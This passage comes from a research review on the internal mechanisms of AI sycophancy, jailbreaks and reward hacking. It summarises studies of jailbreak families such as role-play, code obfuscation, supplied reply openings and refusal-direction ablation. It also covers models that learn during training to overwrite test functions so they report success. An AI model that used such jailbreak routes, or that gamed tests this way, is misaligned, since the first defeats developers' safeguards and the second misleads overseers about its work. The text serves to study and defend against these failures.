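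A simple calculation shows that this explanation would fit the cosines. Suppose the activations contain just two signals at right angles, one of strength a for whether the reply agrees and one of strength t for whether the user's claim is true. Genuine agreement is then at (a, t), sycophantic agreement at (a, −t), correct disagreement at (−a, −t) and mistaken disagreement at (−a, t). If all four are equally common, the two agreement directions are proportional to (a, t) and (a, −t), and their cosine is

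(a² − t²) / (a² + t²).

Before the model has computed whether the claim is true, t is near zero and the cosine is near 1. When t reaches 93% of a, the cosine is 0.07. If t later shrinks relative to a, the directions partly realign. So the published pattern doesn't require two mechanisms for agreeing.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also have causal evidence, since they steered each behavior separately. In Qwen3-30B, adding the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, and no other behavior by more than about 1 point. However, the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Genuine agreement had no room to rise, so a general push toward agreement would also have raised only sycophantic agreement. The researchers steered genuine agreement downward, where sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall. A single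 direction controlling both kinds of agreement could therefore have produced both results.

A harder test, on questions that invite common misconceptions, is more informative because the unsteered model already agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed that behavior about 4.5 times as much as any other, and steering toward genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other. This suggests some real separation between the two, though less than in the controlled data. It doesn't show whether the model has two ways of agreeing or one way combined with a signal about truth.

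Later datasets have the same ambiguity. The sycophancy examples in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pair a true and a false claim with the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right," so a probe can tell them apart only by using something about the claim. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes genuine agreement among its negative examples, so a probe that detects only agreement will fail. This control is useful, but a probe that detects agreement and falsehood together would pass.

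*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a result that counts against the simplest version of the truth explanation. Probes trained on four other kinds of truth transferred to one another but not to cases where a Llama model changed its answer to match the user's. If sycophantic agreement simply activated a general signal for falsehood, those probes should have detected it. A narrower signal could still explain the directions, such as one for conflict between the user's claim and the model's own answer. To test whether the sycophantic direction tracks falsehood or deference, researchers could instruct a model to give the same false answers without any user endorsing them. An equally strong response along that direction would indicate falsehood.

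### Praise and three proposed modes

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer. The truth of the claim can't explain this, because the researchers varied praise independently of whether the user was right. Steering praise in Qwen3-30B hardly changed agreement. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9. The researchers inserted the praise into the responses, so the direction may partly reflect complimentary wording, although they varied the phrasing to limit this.

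A model that stops agreeing with false claims could therefore keep flattering people. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (*Sycophantic Praise*, 2026) estimated how much praise a user's contribution deserved, given its quality and the user's expected ability, and counted anything beyond that as excessive. They found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning.

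Judging praise depends on an outside standard more clearly than judging agreement does. A compliment for solving a simple sum may suit a five-year-old but be excessive for an engineer. Two experienced teachers who judged the responses agreed only moderately with each other and with the researchers.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (July 2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, further divide sycophancy by apparent motive. Across 948 social situations, they used persona prompts to make Gemma-2-9B agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. An AI judge that read only the responses identified the condition 57.8% of the time, but the model's activations separated the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onward.

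That contrast is less striking than it seems. The judge chose among five conditions, so chance was 20%. The three modes also began with different persona prompts, so a classifier that reads activations may only be detecting which prompt the model received. To address this, Jain and colleagues removed the personas and relied on different kinds of social pressure, and a probe still reached 96.7%. But the situations then differed in their text, which would also affect the activations.

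The causal tests give little support for three separate mechanisms. Adding a mode's directions to a neutral run reproduced most of the change in behavior for two of the modes, but removing them from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%. All three modes relied largely on the same attention heads, and only the warmth mode had heads that mattered more to it than to the others. The study shows that activations can contain distinctions that are hard to see in the text, but it is still unclear whether the model uses them to decide when to agree.

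### An opinion as evidence

The opinion heads are easier to interpret if one asks what a model should do with a user's opinion. Suppose a model gives one of four answers a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, and the user proposes one of the others. If users are right with probability q and otherwise choose evenly among the wrong answers, the user's answer becomes the more likely one when

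0.1·q > 0.7·(1 − q)/3,

which means when q is above 70%. For users who are right 80% of the time, changing the answer is correct. For users who are right 60% of the time, it is a mistake. The heads might carry the opinion in exactly the same way in both cases, so registering an opinion can't be a defect in itself.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make this argument about current models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They added a false claim to questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 could answer correctly, and varied only who made the claim. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also adopted a source's claim more often when the prompt gave the source a better record of accuracy. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong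 answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

The user still had slightly more influence than a neutral third party. To test whether this came from seeking approval, the researchers told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim influenced them about as much as before. This is some evidence against the idea that models know the right answer and withhold it to please the user, at least on factual multiple-choice questions. The experiment provides little evidence about flattery or emotional support, where the GPT-4o update did much of its harm.

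Chen and colleagues' comparison with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B supports the same interpretation. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were already among the top ten before post-training. Post-training more than doubled their average effect, from 0.051 to 0.116, but hardly changed the effects of the answer-retrieval heads (0.117 and 0.118). For the base model, the "opinion" was just the sentence "The answer is (B)," so these heads apparently began as a way of using claims in the text.

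Post-training seems to have strengthened an ability the model already had. The default view explains why the ability exists and why preference training might amplify it. A supporter of the aberration view could still call the extra strength a fault because it gives an unsupported opinion more weight than it deserves. But that requires a standard for how much weight a user's opinion deserves, and the useful repair would be to adjust the weight rather than remove the heads.

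### What suppression costs when the user is right

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested how models respond to suggestions that are correct half the time. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus therefore appears much less sycophantic, but it was also much less responsive to trustworthy sources. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to adopt either kind of suggestion, and the two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the leading models. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from open models, most other abilities survived, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

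Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep correct answers when users pushed back without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 32.9 points less often. But when it started with a wrong answer and then received a reference note containing the evidence, it corrected itself 53.7 points less often. This tradeoff is common, but it doesn't always occur. On a set of questions about less well-known entities, the same kind of training improved both behaviors. Training on both goals together removed the side effect on the fact-checking data but failed on some other combinations of model and dataset.

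Ma and colleagues found that the neurons and heads behind the two behaviors overlapped substantially and that their steering directions were partly aligned. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that its sycophancy direction captured agreement in general. Steering against that direction reduced agreement with correct claims about hard facts by 30% under neutral wording, where the model was sycophantic only 5% of the time, but by only 3% under casual wording, where it was sycophantic 93% of the time. Developers who apply such steering everywhere would therefore do the most damage where the model is rarely sycophantic.

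These results seem to conflict with the selective steering that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported because the two groups tested different kinds of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues used questions the model could already answer, so a signal about truth could distinguish a correct user from a mistaken one. Ma and colleagues tested corrections on questions the model had gotten wrong, where its knowledge favors the wrong answer. An intervention that relies on the model's knowledge can preserve agreement with a correct user in the first case and still block a correction in the second, when the user's help matters most.

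*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested whether models accept correct suggestions from users. On 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, a user hesitantly offered the right answer. Models trained simply to distrust users tended to reject it. Rewarding careful reasoning worked better, and a Qwen model trained this way accepted 79.6% of the corrections while still resisting false ones.

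*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" can lead a model to correct its own mistake if it has enough room to reason before answering, and that steering against sycophancy suppresses these corrections too. Nobody has reported how many corrections are lost when the opinion heads are ablated. Measuring this would require a user to state the right answer to questions that Llama gets wrong, and a count of how often Llama corrects itself with and without the heads.

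## Jailbreaks and how refusal fails

A jailbreak makes a model drop a refusal, much as sycophancy makes it drop an answer it would normally give. But models do not refuse until their developers train them to. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested base and safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, on 330 harmful instructions. The base versions gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of them, respectively, and the safety-trained versions to 0% and 2.1%.

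Refusal is therefore an added check on a model that would otherwise comply, much like Claude's "can't answer" response. A jailbreak might succeed because the check fails even though the model detects that the request is harmful. The model might also fail to detect the harm, so that nothing triggers the check. Or its ordinary tendency to continue a text might override the check. The first explanation would best fit the view that AI failures are aberrations, and the third would fit the view that they are default behavior.

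### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early account of jailbreaks, traced them to two features of training, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these goals conflict. To refuse, the model would then have to ignore a harmless-looking instruction or write something that pretraining makes very unlikely.

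The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format even though its safety training never included a refusal in that format.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried, including all 32 from the developers' own safety testing. To check that the content of an attack mattered, they reversed the instructions in one attack based on competing objectives, and GPT-4 gave no forbidden answers.

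These results show that the two ideas are useful for finding jailbreaks. But Wei and colleagues could see only the models' inputs and outputs, so they could not check what happened inside the models. They concluded that jailbreaks were inherent to how developers trained models at the time, a version of the default view. On their account, a larger model would not help with competing objectives, because the conflict is in the training goals. It could also make mismatched generalization worse by adding abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They called for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

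They also pointed out that an adversarially altered image causes a classifier to make an error, whereas a jailbreak brings out something the model can do.

### Safety training that covers only the first few words

Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose safety depended largely on the first few words of its responses. The model began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The rate for the base version of Gemma fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model already continues a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

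The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first word) · P(rest | first word).

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 70% of the time and, once it has started, finishes it 90% of the time. It then gives a complete harmful answer 63% of the time. Training that cuts the 70% to 0.1% without changing how often the model finishes lowers that figure to 0.09%. The model now looks safe in ordinary tests, but if someone gets it past the first word of a harmful answer, it will still finish 90% of the time.

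To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base models' next-token predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when the predictions match. Here p is the safety-trained model's probability for a possible next token, and q is the base model's. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

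Safety training gives models little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. The sample refusals people write for training don't begin with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. Qi and colleagues compare this reliance on an opening refusal to reward hacking, because the model satisfies the training signal without becoming safe in the way its developer wanted.

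Attacks that supply the start of the model's reply exploit shallow safety training. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%. Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, and the model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly. Attacks that append an automatically optimized string of text also succeeded less often, but their success rate fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%, so shallow training explains these attacks less completely.

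This shallowness also makes safety training easy to undo. Six steps of further training on harmful examples raised the original chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the early tokens changed most. More recent training methods have more effect later in the reply. A method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard preference-training method.

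### The refusal direction

Qi and colleagues studied the words of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the activations. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the formatting tokens between the user's request and the reply. For each layer and token position they computed

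r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions).

This gives many candidate directions. The researchers tested them on a separate set of instructions and chose the one that best met three criteria: removing it stopped refusals, adding it caused refusals, and it otherwise changed little.

They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

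Removing the direction permanently from the weights had small side effects. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse.

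This is some of the best evidence for a separable mechanism in any of the four failures, since the researchers showed both cause and selectivity in many models. But they isolated the safeguard, not the ability to write the harmful answer, and in at least one setting the direction was only part of that safeguard. On a second set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B complied 62.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and 4.4% of the time with it.

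Arditi and colleagues also examined one optimized string on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. When they appended it to harmful requests, activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless requests. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added string. The researchers cautioned that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. If so, suppressing it could mean that the model no longer represented the request as harmful.

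### Several directions, and a separate signal for harm

Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for a direction that produces answers to harmful requests when ablated, produces refusals when added, and leaves harmless answers unchanged. They found sets of up to five basis directions b₁, b₂, … at right angles to one another, such that any mixture

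λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … (with every λ at least zero)

also controls refusal.

Directions at right angles can still influence each other in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions where ablating one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together removed refusal more effectively than ablating the original averaged direction. Text added to the prompt also suppressed one of these directions and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. However, the researchers had optimized every direction toward the same target outputs, so the directions may not be fully distinct mechanisms.

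Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, help reconcile evidence for a single refusal direction with evidence for many. They computed directions for 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for clarification.

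Removing a direction had a more specific effect than adding one. After the researchers ablated the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. So models have several partly separate reasons for declining, but adding activation along any of the corresponding directions has much the same effect on how much they refuse overall.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identified a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the formatting tokens after it. Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of whether the request was harmful. Models also refused some requests that they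 judged harmless. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, the harm signal can also survive a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal. Researchers could therefore measure which of the two signals a given attack removes.

### What different attacks change inside the model

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for successful jailbreaks from three families. In Llama-3.1-8B, just before the reply, the results were as follows:

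- Persona framing, which gives the model a character to play, left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal.
- Semantic rewriting, which restates a request in innocent-looking terms, suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal.
- Code obfuscation, which hides a request inside a programming task, suppressed both, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

The rewriting result is odd because a model with an active refusal signal should refuse. Activation along the refusal direction may not have had its usual effect in these prompts, but Chua and colleagues measured the signals without changing them, so they did not test this. The families were less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B, where persona framing and rewriting each left both signals at moderate to high levels. Prompts with code obfuscation again resembled harmless prompts.

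Once the model was writing a harmful answer, both signals became strong for persona framing and rewriting, and the harm signal appeared more weakly for code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly found that harmful answers became easier to detect as they went on. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model knows what it is producing. A simpler explanation is that the activations reflect the harmful text already written. Either way, a developer could use the harm signal to stop the answer.

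#### Role-play

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a benign one on the same topic and in the same form, and presented both with and without a role-play frame. Across four open models and two sets of requests, the frame reduced refusal of the harmful requests from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%.

The researchers then measured how much of the difference between harmful and benign requests survived the frame. If d is the average difference in activations without role-play and d′ the difference with it, the score is

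(d′·d) / (d·d).

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means it has vanished. When role-play got the model to answer a request it had otherwise refused, the score was 0.75–0.80 at the words of the request but only 0.09–0.14 at the start of the reply. When the model still refused, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26–0.30. Most of these comparisons also removed a system message when adding the role-play, but Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

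To test whether activations at the start of the reply matter, Chowdhury and colleagues changed them. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal, and in the best settings it did so for every affected request, but they had computed the difference from those same requests. In a more convincing test on new requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with the outputs from a prompt without the fictional scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads did not have this effect.

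A related edit, which shifted activations toward their average without the scenario, also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. It therefore made the models more likely to refuse in general, as Joad and colleagues would predict. These experiments show that activations at the start of the reply control whether the model refuses. The measurements make it likely that role-play works because the harm signal is lost there, but the experiments don't prove it.

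#### A supplied opening

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, examined attacks that supply the start of the model's reply. These attacks leave the request unchanged, and a transformer processes each position using only earlier text, so, as Kwon notes, the harm signal at the request can't change. Kwon still had to measure its strength. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe for harm gave an average score of 0.975 to harmful requests that the model answered under attack, 0.966 to those it refused without the attack, and 0.055 to benign ones. The attack cut refusals from 100% to 3%.

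Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the supplied opening. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect. To test whether the opening had been suppressing a safety mechanism, Kwon repeated the experiment on the base model, which has no safety training. Harmful content fell there too, from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked other attention instead. In a 7-billion-weight base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control.

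The attack therefore works mostly through ordinary text continuation. Safety training adds a small tendency to refuse. When Kwon blocked the attention, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did. Kwon strengthened this tendency by computing the difference between the activations of a refusing and a complying model and adding it early in the reply. This raised refusals of new harmful requests to 74%, while refusals of benign requests under the same attack rose only from 12% to 18%.

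Kwon also removed attention heads one at a time and found that none mattered for refusal on its own. This is compatible with the single direction that Arditi and colleagues ablated, because many heads can write to it. But it means the safeguard has no single location in the network.

Signals measured during a reply can be misleading. In one of Kwon's controls, forcing a harmless, off-topic opening onto a harmful request lowered the harm signal at the start of the reply even more than the attack did. A low reading there may reflect only the words at that position.

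### Which jailbreaks are failed safeguards

These findings support a different explanation for each family:

| Attack family | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the reply | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing and role-play | Present | Weak | Failed safeguard |
| Optimized string | Not measured separately | Weak | Probably a failed safeguard |
| Semantic rewriting | Missing in Llama | Present | Failure to recognize harm |
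| Code obfuscation | Missing | Missing | Failure to recognize harm |
| Supplied opening | Present | Unchanged | Text continuation |

Role-play jailbreaks are the strongest evidence for the view that failures are aberrations. Normally, a model's signal that a request is harmful leads it to refuse, but in role-play the signal is present and the refusal doesn't follow. This failure may still come from developers deliberately training models to stay in a role and follow instructions. The competing-objectives explanation predicts that refusal weakens when those habits conflict with safety. No one has yet traced the weakened link between the harm signal and refusal to that training.

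The optimized string is harder to classify because Arditi and colleagues measured only one direction. They took it from the tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal. Arditi and colleagues also discuss an earlier study, which found that such strings hardly change a model's representation of harm. Both facts suggest that a safeguard failed.

When code obfuscation hides a harmful request, the model's check for harm may be working exactly as trained but receiving no sign of harm. This fits mismatched generalization, since the model understands the hidden request well enough to answer it. Rewriting a request has a similar effect in Llama, but the rewritten request can come close to one that a model should answer. Whether complying is a failure then depends on how much weight people give to the request's wording versus its likely purpose.

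Jailbreaks that supply the opening of the model's answer fit the view that failures are default behavior. The chat model continues the text much as the base model would, and safety training that mainly covered the first few words has little influence once those words are in place.

### Coupling the two signals

Chua and colleagues used their measurements to design a repair, also called HARC. If a harm signal always came with a refusal signal, an attacker would have to suppress both. They trained small additions to the weights to minimize, for harmful requests,

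max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines between the model's activations and the two directions, and m is a target level. The loss is zero only if both signals reach the target. For harmless requests, the training pushed both signals down to zero or below. The researchers applied the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the reply, trained the model on explicit refusals, and penalized changes in its answers to harmless requests.

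The researchers tested four families of attack and counted refusals on two sets of requests that a model should answer. One set, XSTest, consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| | Llama-3.1-8B before | after | Qwen-2.5-7B before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of four families | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Attack success, semantic rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
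| Attack success, code obfuscation | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Wrong refusals, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Wrong refusals, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Average scores on tests of general ability hardly changed. Wrong refusals rose only for Llama on CoCoNot, by 0.7 points. Other methods caused far more wrong refusals. One that changes the activations for harmful requests more broadly cut average attack success on Llama to 7.8%, but the model then wrongly refused 87.8% of the XSTest requests. The version of Qwen trained with that method refused all of them.

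Chua and colleagues found drawbacks when they combined HARC with standard preference training. On Llama, the combination reduced average attack success to 1.5% but raised wrong refusals on CoCoNot to 19.5%. On Qwen, attack success was 26.0%, higher than with HARC alone.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the coupling itself. Chua and colleagues compared HARC with plain fine-tuning on the same data. With plain fine-tuning, Llama had 15.7% attack success and 23.9% wrong refusals on XSTest. But plain fine-tuning also lacked the penalty for changing harmless answers, which may account for much of the difference in wrong refusals.

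The weak result on code obfuscation supports the view that these attacks work because the model fails to recognize the harm. Coupling can strengthen a harm signal only where the model already has one, and these prompts produce almost none before the reply. Larger models don't avoid the problem. The untreated Llama-3.1-70B complied with 68.8% of the code attacks, about twice the rate of the 8B version. Chua and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's better understanding of the disguised requests. HARC lowered the 70B model's compliance to 24.2% on code attacks and to below 1% on each of the other three families.

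Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attacks designed by people who know how it works. They found that someone with access to the model's weights could undo HARC by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. They attribute this to the same narrowness that keeps HARC's side effects small.

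## How reward hacking emerges in training

Training itself can teach a model to reward hack, whereas a jailbreak gets around something that safety training added. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely, so a model that finds a way to score well without doing the task may learn to rely on it. In a well-known case, a model trained on a racing game steered its boat in circles, collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

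Some writers define reward hacking very broadly. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* uses the term whenever an AI gets high reward without following the developer's intent, and includes sycophancy. By that definition, the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update was also reward hacking. Most experiments use coding tasks, where it is easier to tell cheating from honest work.

### Hackable proxies

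The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the score used in training the proxy reward and what the designer actually wants the true reward. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

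In other words, a change that improves the proxy score can make the real result worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although the owner prefers the latter. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all.

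That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, which earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all random policies are allowed, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Language models choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so an imperfect score for a language model is almost certainly hackable.

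The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because "hackable" covers any reversal, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to ordinary usage. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a base policy, and optimizing the proxy counts as hacking if the true reward ends up lower than under that policy.

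Both definitions compare the training score with a second reward that training never uses. Reward hacking is therefore defined as a failure by a standard outside training, unlike, say, a crash.

### One update with eight attempts

A common training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek also used it for the model that invented the three birthdays. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ. The method then computes the attempt's advantage,

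Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt when its advantage, Aᵢ, is positive and lowers it when Aᵢ is negative, in proportion to the size of Aᵢ. Two other terms limit how far the model moves in one step and how far it drifts from a reference model.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding problem. A program that runs earns 0.5, and passing all the tests earns another 3. One attempt solves the problem and scores 3.5. Two replace the tests with code that always reports success and also score 3.5 each. The other five run but fail the tests, so they score 0.5 each.

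The mean reward is (3 × 3.5 + 5 × 0.5)/8 = 1.625, and the standard deviation is about 1.45. Each success has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.625)/1.45, or about 1.29, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.77. The honest solution and the two hacks receive the same upward push because the formula doesn't account for how an attempt earned its reward. Together, the hacks get two-thirds of the total upward push.

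The same training update reinforces both reward hacks and good programming, and it works correctly in both cases. This is the core of the view that reward hacking is default behavior.

Training also reinforces a successful attempt more strongly when fewer other attempts in its group succeed. If a fraction p of the group earns the high score and the rest earn the low one, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p).

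| Group of eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Hacks' share of the upward push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hack, 7 failures | 2.65 | All |
| 1 honest solution, 2 hacks, 5 failures | 1.29 | Two-thirds |
| 6 honest solutions, 1 hack, 1 failure | 0.38 | One-seventh |

So training reinforces a hack most strongly when the model can't solve the problem any other way. The formula leaves out how widely a hack applies. A function that always reports success works on every problem, while a solution to one problem may be little help with the next, so hacks may also spread faster than honest solutions.

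### Failed hacking, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, watched reward hacking emerge in two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, so that any hacking would come from the training in the study.

The models were trained on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, with the same rewards as in the example above. At each of 200 steps, they made 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. The prompt gave the problem description and the outline of the function to write, but not the tests. In the hacking condition, the models could overwrite run_tests(), the function that checked their work. The researchers never prompted them to do so.

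Both models went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds.

1. In roughly the first 10 steps, many attempts rewrote the test function but earned little. The models filled it with real checks, which their own programs then failed.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting tests, but now the function did little more than print a message such as "All tests passed." These attempts earned the full 3.5, and hacking took over.

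Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking. Their examples could also be innocent, since a programmer who writes a function called run_tests() normally puts checks in it. One of Phi's checks even had the wrong expected answer. The models may have started with an ordinary coding habit and found the cheat by varying it. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing answer looks like from their honest attempts in the second phase, but did not test this.

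The researchers suspected that hacking returned because the models earned too little reward from honest solutions. To test this, they first switched to easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving these honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking.

Easier problems differ from hard ones in many ways, so Wu and Tang also limited honest reward directly. They capped the number of correct solutions that could count toward each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256 attempts. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the cap was lower. Because the problems stayed the same, this is good evidence that scarce honest reward drives the rebound, as one would expect from the GRPO formula.

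### A direction for shortcuts

Reward hacking doesn't require anything unusual inside the models. To see how models represent hacking, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In each pair, one sentence games a measure and the other respects its purpose. For example, a worker paid per closed support ticket either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, which correctly sorted all 20 remaining pairs.

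They then measured how far each coding attempt's activations pointed along that direction. Hacks tended to score clearly higher than other attempts, both correct and incorrect. The average shortcut score rose along with the hacking rate in models trained with access to the tests, and stayed flat in models trained without it. The researchers built directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated in the same way, but these followed hacking much less consistently.

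The direction hardly changed. Wu and Tang recomputed it in models trained with and without the loophole, and its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99. Training therefore made the models act more often in a way they already represented as gaming a measure.

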